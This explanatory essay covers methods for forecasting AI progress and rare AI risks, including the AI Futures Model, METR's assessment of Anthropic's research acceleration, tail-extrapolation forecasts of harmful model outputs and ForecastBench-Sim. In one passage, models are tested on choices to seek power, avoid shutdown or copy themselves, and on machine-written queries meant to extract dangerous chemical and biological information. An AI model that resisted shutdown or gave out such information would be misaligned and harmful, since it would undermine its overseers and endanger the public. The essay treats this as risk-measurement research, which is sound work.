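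A curve that fits the past well may still give a poor forecast. A curve with as many adjustable numbers as there are data points can pass through all of them, and titotal counted at least nine such numbers in one version of the *AI 2027* model, against 11 points in METR's data. Even three can be too many, as titotal showed by fitting two accelerating curves with three each. Both matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

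Withholding recent data helps only if nobody uses the withheld data to choose the curve. If someone tries 20 worthless curves and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the test by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. A backtest also covers only conditions that have already occurred. AI did not do a large share of AI research in any period before 2026, so no backtest could show how much progress would speed up when it did.

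### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with one that calculates the pace of progress from its inputs. The AI Futures Model works in a cycle:

1. Effective compute represents how capable the leading company's models are. It is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a method that gets the same result with half the computing power doubles it.
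2. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. This share follows an S-shaped curve.
3. Human programmers and AI agents together supply coding labour. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, determines how much the company learns from each one. AI's research taste also improves as effective compute grows.
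5. The experiments make software more efficient, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

Whether progress accelerates depends on how strong this feedback is compared with whatever slows progress down. The forecasters expect computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. Suppose training compute now grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If growth in training compute falls to twofold, software efficiency must grow sixfold a year to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. That is about 1.6 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale, so AI would need to speed up software research considerably just to prevent a slowdown.

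The trend already includes some help from AI, so a forecaster who fits a curve to recent progress and then adds the effect of AI assistance counts today's assistance twice. The AI Futures Model contained an approximation that double-counted in this way until August 2026, when an update removed it because AI's contribution was no longer negligible. The update also added a simulation of each new model's training, since a better method has no effect on a model's abilities until the company uses it in training. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

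The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. At first the forecasters based this on METR's time horizon, guessing what horizon such a system would have and how fast the horizon was growing. In its April update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and that Lifland had shortened his to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

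These results depend heavily on whether horizons grow faster than exponentially. One reader set the December version to make every doubling equally hard, which delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder to 2042.

### Uplift and revenue

By August 2026, the forecasters thought the time horizon had serious weaknesses for this purpose. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue.

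The uplift method extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help. If U₀ is the current uplift, U* is the uplift that corresponds to the Automated Coder, and uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach the threshold in May 2028.

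The current uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study of software developers, as something like a lower bound. At the other extreme, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives April 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

Developer trials and staff surveys are both flawed measures of AI uplift. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to join METR's new trial because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure the working time of people who ran several AI agents at once. The missing developers were probably those whom AI helped most, so the trial probably underestimates uplift, whereas staff surveys probably overestimate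 it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it judged that the company's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing and the difficulty people have with such questions.

Biased surveys could still show how fast uplift grows if the bias stays the same. If staff always report twice the true value of uplift minus 1, the measured doubling time is still right, and the predicted date is only one doubling time too early. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

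The revenue method assumes that the leading company's annualised revenue grows exponentially with its ECI value. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the Automated Coder.

The growth of total revenue can speed up even if no company grows faster. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold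 in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

In August, forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence, since he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because he guessed the inputs for all three methods and the methods share assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. The forecasters' ranges were also wide. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance to a date between January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland gave the same chance to a date between June 2027 and October 2070.

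### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic was an early test of the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it occupied the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time investigators for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

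METR's central estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks has become twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence of a speedup is mainly AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

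That interval assumes METR's main analysis is right, and other ways of analysing the data widen the range to between 1.1 and 2.9. Including all developers' models gives a lower figure of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Recent scores may be higher because of a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, rather than a faster rate of improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a jump could explain the public models' scores taken alone. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out, because they continued to improve quickly after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found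 that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

AECI rises by about 29 points a year at METR's estimated rate, up from about 15 before, and by about 25 at dprkay's. The two forecasts for next year are therefore similar. Growth would return to about 15 points a year only if there had been a jump with no lasting change in slope.

The cause of the acceleration matters more for later years. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Lorica notes that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year.

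In a November 2026 note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but a year later. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced them, while Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up across the industry, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

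If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new rate. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should accelerate further. Suppose this acceleration would double the rate again within a year. After six months, AECI would have risen about 17 points with the acceleration and 14.5 without it, a difference that one unusually good model could account for. After a year, the gains would be about 42 and 29 points, and the two explanations would be much easier to tell apart.

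METR couldn't publish all its evidence on this because Anthropic redacted some of it, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

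Small differences in these estimates can determine whether a company has crossed a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its risk report gave a central estimate just below 2. It also reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

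### What a doubling of pace requires

Cotra explains that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of 2 to double the pace of progress, because capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If each contributes half of the growth and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If software contributes two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

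Software progress in turn requires both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of each, which makes them equally important. Labour must then increase by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster and need still more labour as a result, so she guesses that the current uplift is around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

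The result is sensitive to the formula. If progress were proportional to labour to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same speed-up would require 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. Even the lower end is above Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2 for coding, and he assumed that uplift was higher in coding than in research as a whole. With his doubling time of five months, coding uplift would have reached only about 2.5 by November. If METR's estimate is right, the August model probably started with too low an uplift and may also have assumed that uplift would grow too slowly.

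### A forecast that failed within three months

Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report. This roughly matches the published numbers, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, which gives a speed-up of 1.72. The most aggressive August version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up at least this large by November.

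A result this improbable could be strong evidence against the model. If a rival model had given it a 40% probability, and the speed-up really was 1.7 or more, the likelihood ratio would be at least 10 in the rival's favour.

But nobody observed the speed-up directly. Suppose METR's method would produce an estimate this high 60% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 15% of the time if it were lower. Under the AI Futures Model, the probability of such an estimate was 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.15, or about 17%. Under the rival it was 33%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2. The 60% and 15% are invented, but treating an uncertain estimate as a fact can easily make the evidence look several times stronger than it is.

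Lifland and his colleagues revised their forecasts in two ways. They ran the existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. They also extended several simple trends. Their main target was now the Superhuman AI Researcher, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

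| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

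Filtering runs is a legitimate use of Bayes' rule if the model can be trusted for the runs that remain. Here, at most one run in 25 remained, and the forecasters had chosen the inputs to describe likely futures, not these extreme ones. In a typical surviving run, AI's research taste had reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. If that is wrong, the runs may match METR's estimate for the wrong reason. Also requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the forecast later, because this meant that AI's contribution had grown more slowly than in most of the surviving runs.

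The simple trends somewhat support an early date, but they aren't independent of METR's report or of each other. Several use data from Anthropic alone, and two rely on what its staff say about their own productivity. If Anthropic's recent progress was partly a delayed benefit from reasoning training, several of these predictions could be too early at once.

The forecasters' new expectation of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most aggressive of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland's median for AI at the level of top experts had moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by that November. Such large changes in both directions suggest that the newest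 dates could also move by years.

The forecasters analysed the failure quickly but reached no firm conclusion about its cause. Not everyone was surprised, since Anthropic had estimated, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before METR's report, a speed-up of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz asked people who revised their forecasts sharply in November whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. He thought they should have changed their forecasts earlier and that some were now going too far. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

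### Fast scores and slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society.

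METR's assessment is compatible with the chasm, because its headline figure covers well-specified tasks. Even the evidence on research taste is limited in this way. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks whose answers could be verified. If open-ended judgement improves more slowly than performance on such tasks, it may become the bottleneck in AI research. A straight line through recent AECI values would then predict automation too early.

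The argument about institutions applies less to research inside an AI company than to the wider economy. Anthropic can change its working methods much faster than a hospital system or a government, and its researchers can use a new model before anyone else can. Slow institutions could therefore delay AI's effects on most jobs without much delaying a runaway speed-up of research.

Because both sides expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, another year of rapid gains on AECI would do little to settle their disagreement. A model that repeatedly chose better research directions than Anthropic's scientists would be much stronger evidence for the AI Futures Project's view. If models kept failing at such work while AECI rose by another 29 points, that would support the view of Kapoor and his colleagues.

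## Experiments in which rare events can be repeated

A runaway speed-up of AI research would happen only once, so researchers can't measure its frequency. They can make other rare events happen thousands of times in an experiment and compare forecasts with the actual frequencies. One experiment did this with harmful outputs from language models, and another with disasters in computer games.

### Rare outputs from a language model

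Before releasing a model, a company may test it on a few thousand queries, but users then send it billions. A dangerous answer that comes up once in a million queries probably won't appear in the tests, but it will appear many times in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to forecast such answers from small tests in which none had occurred.

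Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Researchers can often calculate this without waiting for a harmful answer, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Even when every query in a test got a refusal, they can therefore find that some queries were much more likely than others to get a harmful answer.

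Most of the danger usually comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The highest probability rises as users send more queries, and Jones and colleagues found that it does so in a regular way.

### Extending the tail

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. One of its main results is that if the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution, that distribution is one of three types. The Gumbel type arises when the tail falls off roughly exponentially. The other two apply to heavier tails and to certain quantities with a fixed upper limit.

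Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. They assume that the largest scores are of the Gumbel type. If so, the share S(ψ) of queries that score above a high level ψ follows

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The highest score among n queries should be near the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

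ψ = −(ln n + b) / a

If p is the probability and n is the number of queries, −ln p is proportional to n to the power 1/a, so each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by the same factor. Fitting a straight line through the ten highest scores in the small test gives estimates of a and b.

The argument for the Gumbel type is partly an analogy with training. Training a language model with more computing power lowers its average error along a similar curve, and picking the best of more queries is a bit like training for longer. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only a comparison with larger samples can show whether it works.

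Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, and the tenth highest, which about one query in 100 exceeds, is 1 in a million. For simplicity, this example draws the line through these two points only. The number of zeros falls from six to four, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds:

| Queries | −log₁₀ p | Highest elicitation probability |
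|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Continuing the hundredfold rise between the first two rows would give a probability of 1 for 100,000 queries and an impossible 100 for a million.

The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. The forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 3,000 if the highest measured probability had been 1 in 100,000, and about 1 in 6 if it had been 1 in 1,000. Using ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues say their forecasts are still sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

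The total risk can be high even if no single query is likely to get a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting one, the chance that at least one query does is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000 others, extrapolating by a factor of up to 900. For the total risk, they extended this to 500,000 queries, 5,000 times their smallest sample, by drawing repeatedly from the same collection.

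They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores in the small test, so that ordinary queries determine the forecast for the extreme ones. These are the typical errors, as factors:

| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 240 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

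The bell curve underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Typical queries did not reliably predict the worst ones, and relying on them mostly made the model look safer than it was.

Many of the probabilities were so small that an error by a factor of 50 made no practical difference. The average error in the highest elicitation probability was less than two percentage points. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by a factor of a hundred or more on average.

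Those results concern the probability of one exact sentence or, for the share of queries above a set level, of a key word in it, which both take little computation. A smaller and more realistic experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. With up to 10,000 queries, forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, while assuming that it would stay at its level in the small test was off by a factor of 3. In some cases, no query in the small test had an elicitation probability above 50%, but one in the larger set did. The method predicted this 75% of the time.

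Jones and colleagues also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their method's forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the bell curve. When the researchers averaged over ten questions at a time, the two methods were about equally accurate. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it acts freely.

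### Replaying a simulated world

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench-Sim (November 2026) tests how well language models forecast events in a simulated world. A computer runs the world up to some point and saves it. The models read a report on the world and give probabilities for later events. The computer then restarts the world from the saved state 1,000 times, with different random numbers each time. If a nuclear meltdown happens in 12 of the 1,000 replays, its probability was about 1.2%, so a forecast of 10% was too high even if a meltdown happened in a particular run.

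In June, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) presented an earlier version that used only one continuation of each game. As in real life, a single outcome couldn't show whether 1% or 10% was the better forecast.

The idea of rerunning a world to test forecasts dates back to at least 2017. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a programme to improve forecasts of what would have happened under different circumstances. It was run by IARPA, the intelligence research agency that sponsored the first superforecasting tournaments. Under the 2017 plan, forecasters would read reports on games of Civilization played by computers, and the organisers would rerun the games to score the forecasts. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* reports that hundreds of people did make predictions about complex simulations, which were used because real history cannot be rerun.

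Lee and colleagues tested 24 language models on rare events in two games. The first was Micropolis, an open-source version of SimCity, which they ran with no mayor and with random disasters switched on. They saved 15 cities at two points each and asked the models about events such as meltdowns and repeated earthquakes over the next three to ten game years. The second was FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. Questions about it included whether one of the civilisations would be eliminated. A third simulation, of an epidemic, tested forecasts of the effects of vaccination.

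Replays take little computing time. A thousand replays of one Micropolis city take less than two minutes on a single processor core, and 8,000 FreeCiv games took about three hours on 27 cloud machines.

### Excess bits

A question in this benchmark counts as rare, or "tail", if its event happened in at least one replay but no more than 5% of them. Lee and colleagues chose these questions by how often the event happened across replays, not by whether it happened in one particular run. If they had graded only the disasters that occurred, forecasters could have scored best by predicting disaster every time.

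Averaging ordinary Brier scores would hide skill on questions about rare events, as in Paleka and colleagues' example of rare events mixed with coin flips. If an event has true probability q, the expected score includes q(1 − q) regardless of the forecaster's skill. This term is 0.25 for a coin flip but only about 0.01 for a 1% event. ForecastBench-Sim subtracts it, leaving an "excess" Brier score of (f − q)² for a forecast f.

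This is still a poor measure near zero, where large relative errors are small absolute ones. Any two forecasts between 0% and 5% differ by at most 0.0025 on a tail question. Lee and colleagues therefore use excess bits, which is the expected log score penalty beyond what a forecaster who knew q would get, with logarithms in base 2:

excess bits = q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

It is zero when f = q. Here are some examples:

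| True probability | Forecast | Excess Brier | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.029 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0016 | 0.036 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.0361 | 0.261 |

By the Brier score, forecasting 60% for a coin flip is about six times as bad as forecasting 5% for a 1% event. In excess bits, the 5% forecast is slightly worse. The two measures differ even more when a forecaster gives the 1% event a probability of 0.1%. This tenfold underestimate barely affects her Brier score, but in excess bits it is about two thirds as bad as the error on the coin flip.

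The benchmark treats forecasts below 0.1% as 0.1% so that nobody gets an infinite penalty. This floor and the number of replays both limit how rare an event it can test. An event with a true probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never happening in 1,000 replays. In Micropolis, 826 of the 3,000 questions were about events that never happened. Lee and colleagues left them out of the tail set because their true probabilities could have been anything from zero to about 0.3%. With more computing time, they could test rarer events. A thousand processor cores could run about 100 million Micropolis replays in a few hours, enough to see a one-in-a-million event about 100 times.

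### What the models got right and wrong

Every model overestimated rare events. In Micropolis the average true probability was 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In FreeCiv the true average was 2%, and the models' averages ranged from 13% to 34%. No model beat a constant forecast of 5% on the tail questions, but that forecast has an unfair advantage because it relies on inside knowledge that no correct answer is above 5%.

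A fairer comparison is with the base rate, which is how often the same kind of event happened in the other simulated cities or games. In Micropolis, 16 of the 24 models beat the base rate. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 0.048 excess bits, against 0.124 for the base rate. More capable models, as measured by ECI, were generally better at judging rare events in this game and exaggerated less.

In FreeCiv only nine models beat the base rate. These models gave low probabilities to everything, which probably explains their scores better than any skill at recognising rare events. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on rare events but ranked 22nd of 24 on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on those questions and 18th on rare events. The models could hardly tell likely events from unlikely ones. Their forecasts averaged 26% for events with a true probability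 of about 9%, and only 38% for events with a true probability of about 91%. A model can therefore score well on rare events alone by habitually giving low probabilities, much as the no-change forecaster does well in years without a pandemic.

The size of the exaggeration depended on how the researchers asked, so a fixed correction, such as dividing a language model's estimate of AI catastrophe by ten, would be unreliable. Eight of the models gave forecasts for rare events that were on average 15 percentage points too high when they answered one Micropolis question at a time, and 7 points too high when they answered 50 at a time. The instructions showed 0.65 as an example of how to write an answer, and GPT-5 Mini gave exactly 0.65 to about a quarter of the questions it received singly. Copying this example may explain part of the difference, but the researchers did not establish this.

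Some of the models' errors were unavoidable because the replays start from the complete saved game, while the models saw only a report, which in FreeCiv didn't include a map. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting each model allowed, so these results may underestimate what the models can do. For Micropolis, the instructions named the Brier score, which rewards precision near zero only slightly. Nobody has tested whether naming the log score would help.

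The models made a different error when forecasting quantities, such as how many cities a civilisation would capture: their forecasts tended to be too low. The true value should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but it did so 56% of the time in FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, where the true value exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time at 20 weeks. This is some evidence that errors in a simulated world also occur with real data. However, Lee and colleagues had selected large outbreaks and started the forecasts before the peak, which makes underestimates more likely.

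### What carries over to AI development

Both experiments allowed forecasts to be checked because the small sample and the large one came from the same process. Jones and colleagues drew both from one collection of machine-written queries, and every replay in ForecastBench-Sim starts from the same saved state and follows the same rules. In real use, the process changes as users invent new ways to get around a model's safeguards and companies put models to new uses.

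No statistical method can extrapolate to a type of query that is missing from the sample. Suppose that one deployed query in 10,000 comes from an expert whose queries produce a harmful answer 10% of the time. About nine in ten tests with 1,000 queries would contain no expert queries. A line fitted to the ordinary queries might predict a highest elicitation probability of 1 in 60 among 100,000 queries, as in the table above. The true figure would be at least 1 in 10, and the ten or so expert queries alone would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

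The length of the extrapolation is also a problem. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, far more than Jones and colleagues tested, though they suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only "slightly more extrapolation". Their forecasts also tended to be slightly too high, and the excess grew with the length of the extrapolation. A company could reduce both problems by continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and refitting the line as queries accumulate.

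AI development provides no such larger sample. 2027 won't be another draw from the process that produced 2026, because the models will be better and AI will do more of the research. A failed query can have a measurable chance of success, such as 1 in 10,000, but nobody knows how to measure how close a year without a runaway speed-up came to having one. Uplift may be the nearest equivalent, but nobody knows how much of it would be enough to cause a runaway speed-up.

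Researchers can run a model of AI development thousands of times, as the AI Futures Project does, and count the runs that produce explosive progress. That count shows what the model's assumptions imply. In FreeCiv, the program is the whole world being forecast, so an event's frequency across replays estimates its true probability. For AI, researchers would first have to show that the simulation resembles reality, and they have no data on the part that matters most.

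Replaying worlds can still show which forecasters can tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance. But a model's skill with rare events in one game only weakly predicted its skill in the other. The rankings of the 24 models on tail questions in Micropolis and FreeCiv had a correlation of 0.35, which could be due to chance, while their overall rankings had a correlation of 0.82. If skill with rare events carries over so poorly between two computer games, a good score in both is little reason to trust a forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe.

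Tail extrapolation is more useful for risks that consist of many similar events. It can estimate how often users will get dangerous help from a particular model over the next few months, as long as their queries resemble those in the test. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe from misuse requires both that rate and the chance that someone who gets such help will cause a disaster with it. Neither experiment measured that chance.

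## Conditional forecasts and early warning signs

Nobody can replay the development of AI to see how often it ends in catastrophe, so some forecasters look for crux questions, which resolve soon and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the distant risk. Strong crux questions are hard to find, partly because a person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is.

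### The arithmetic of a crux

Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance. She says she would raise this to 25% if AI systems showed a certain dangerous ability within four years, and she gives that sign a 20% chance of appearing. These answers determine what she must believe if it doesn't appear. Let P be her current probability of catastrophe, s the chance of the sign, P₁ her probability if the sign appears and P₀ her probability if it doesn't. Then

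P = sP₁ + (1 − s)P₀

so P₀ is (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.25) / 0.80, or 6.25%. Someone who would worry more if the sign appeared, but no less if it didn't, is contradicting herself. The fall should also be gradual. If the sign has a steady chance of appearing over the four years, and two years pass without it, her probability should be about 8.2%.

The formula also limits how much a warning sign can raise the estimated probability of catastrophe. Since sP₁ can't exceed P, the probability after seeing the sign (P₁) is at most the current probability (P) divided by the sign's chance of appearing (s). Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance can't consistently believe that a sign with a 10% chance of appearing would raise her estimate to 50%, because the chance of seeing the sign and then a catastrophe would already be 5%.

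To compare questions, a forecaster can calculate how far each one should move her belief on average, which is 2s(P₁ − P) for a sign that raises it. Another measure is how much the answer should improve her expected Brier score on the catastrophe question, as a share of the improvement from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Here are three possible signs for someone who starts at 10%:

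| Chance of the sign | Belief if it appears | Belief if it doesn't | Average change | Share of full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 6.25% | 6 points | 6.3% |
| 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 1.6 points | 7.2% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.9 points | 0.25% |

The 20% sign would change her belief the most on average, but the 1% sign scores slightly higher on the other measure because seeing it would make her nearly certain. The 90% sign is almost useless on both measures because she already expects it.

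Learning whether a warning sign has appeared may change two people's minds without reducing their expected disagreement. Each person's current belief equals the average of what she would believe if the sign appeared and if it didn't, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. So if the more worried person would stay more worried either way, the expected gap between them can shrink only if they disagree about how likely the sign is.

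For example, suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of the warning sign at 60%. They would raise their catastrophe forecast to 26% if the sign appeared and lower it to 11% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and the chance of the sign at 20%, and would move to 0.4% or 0.05%. If the sign's real chance is 40%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap between their catastrophe forecasts falls from 19.9 percentage points to 16.8. The gap narrows if the sign doesn't appear but grows to 25.6 points if it does, although the ratio between their forecasts then falls from 167 to 65.

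### A search for the best cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

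Over eight weeks the participants read and debated, and proposed crux questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

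One of the best questions resolving by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their views. Years of progress without such a finding would reassure the worried group.

The institute expects one of its top cruxes to narrow the disagreement by about 5% when it resolves, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants. If questions didn't overlap and each closed 5% of the remaining gap, it would take 14 to halve the disagreement. Real cruxes do overlap, so it would probably take more, but the institute didn't measure how closely its questions were related. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe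 would happen.

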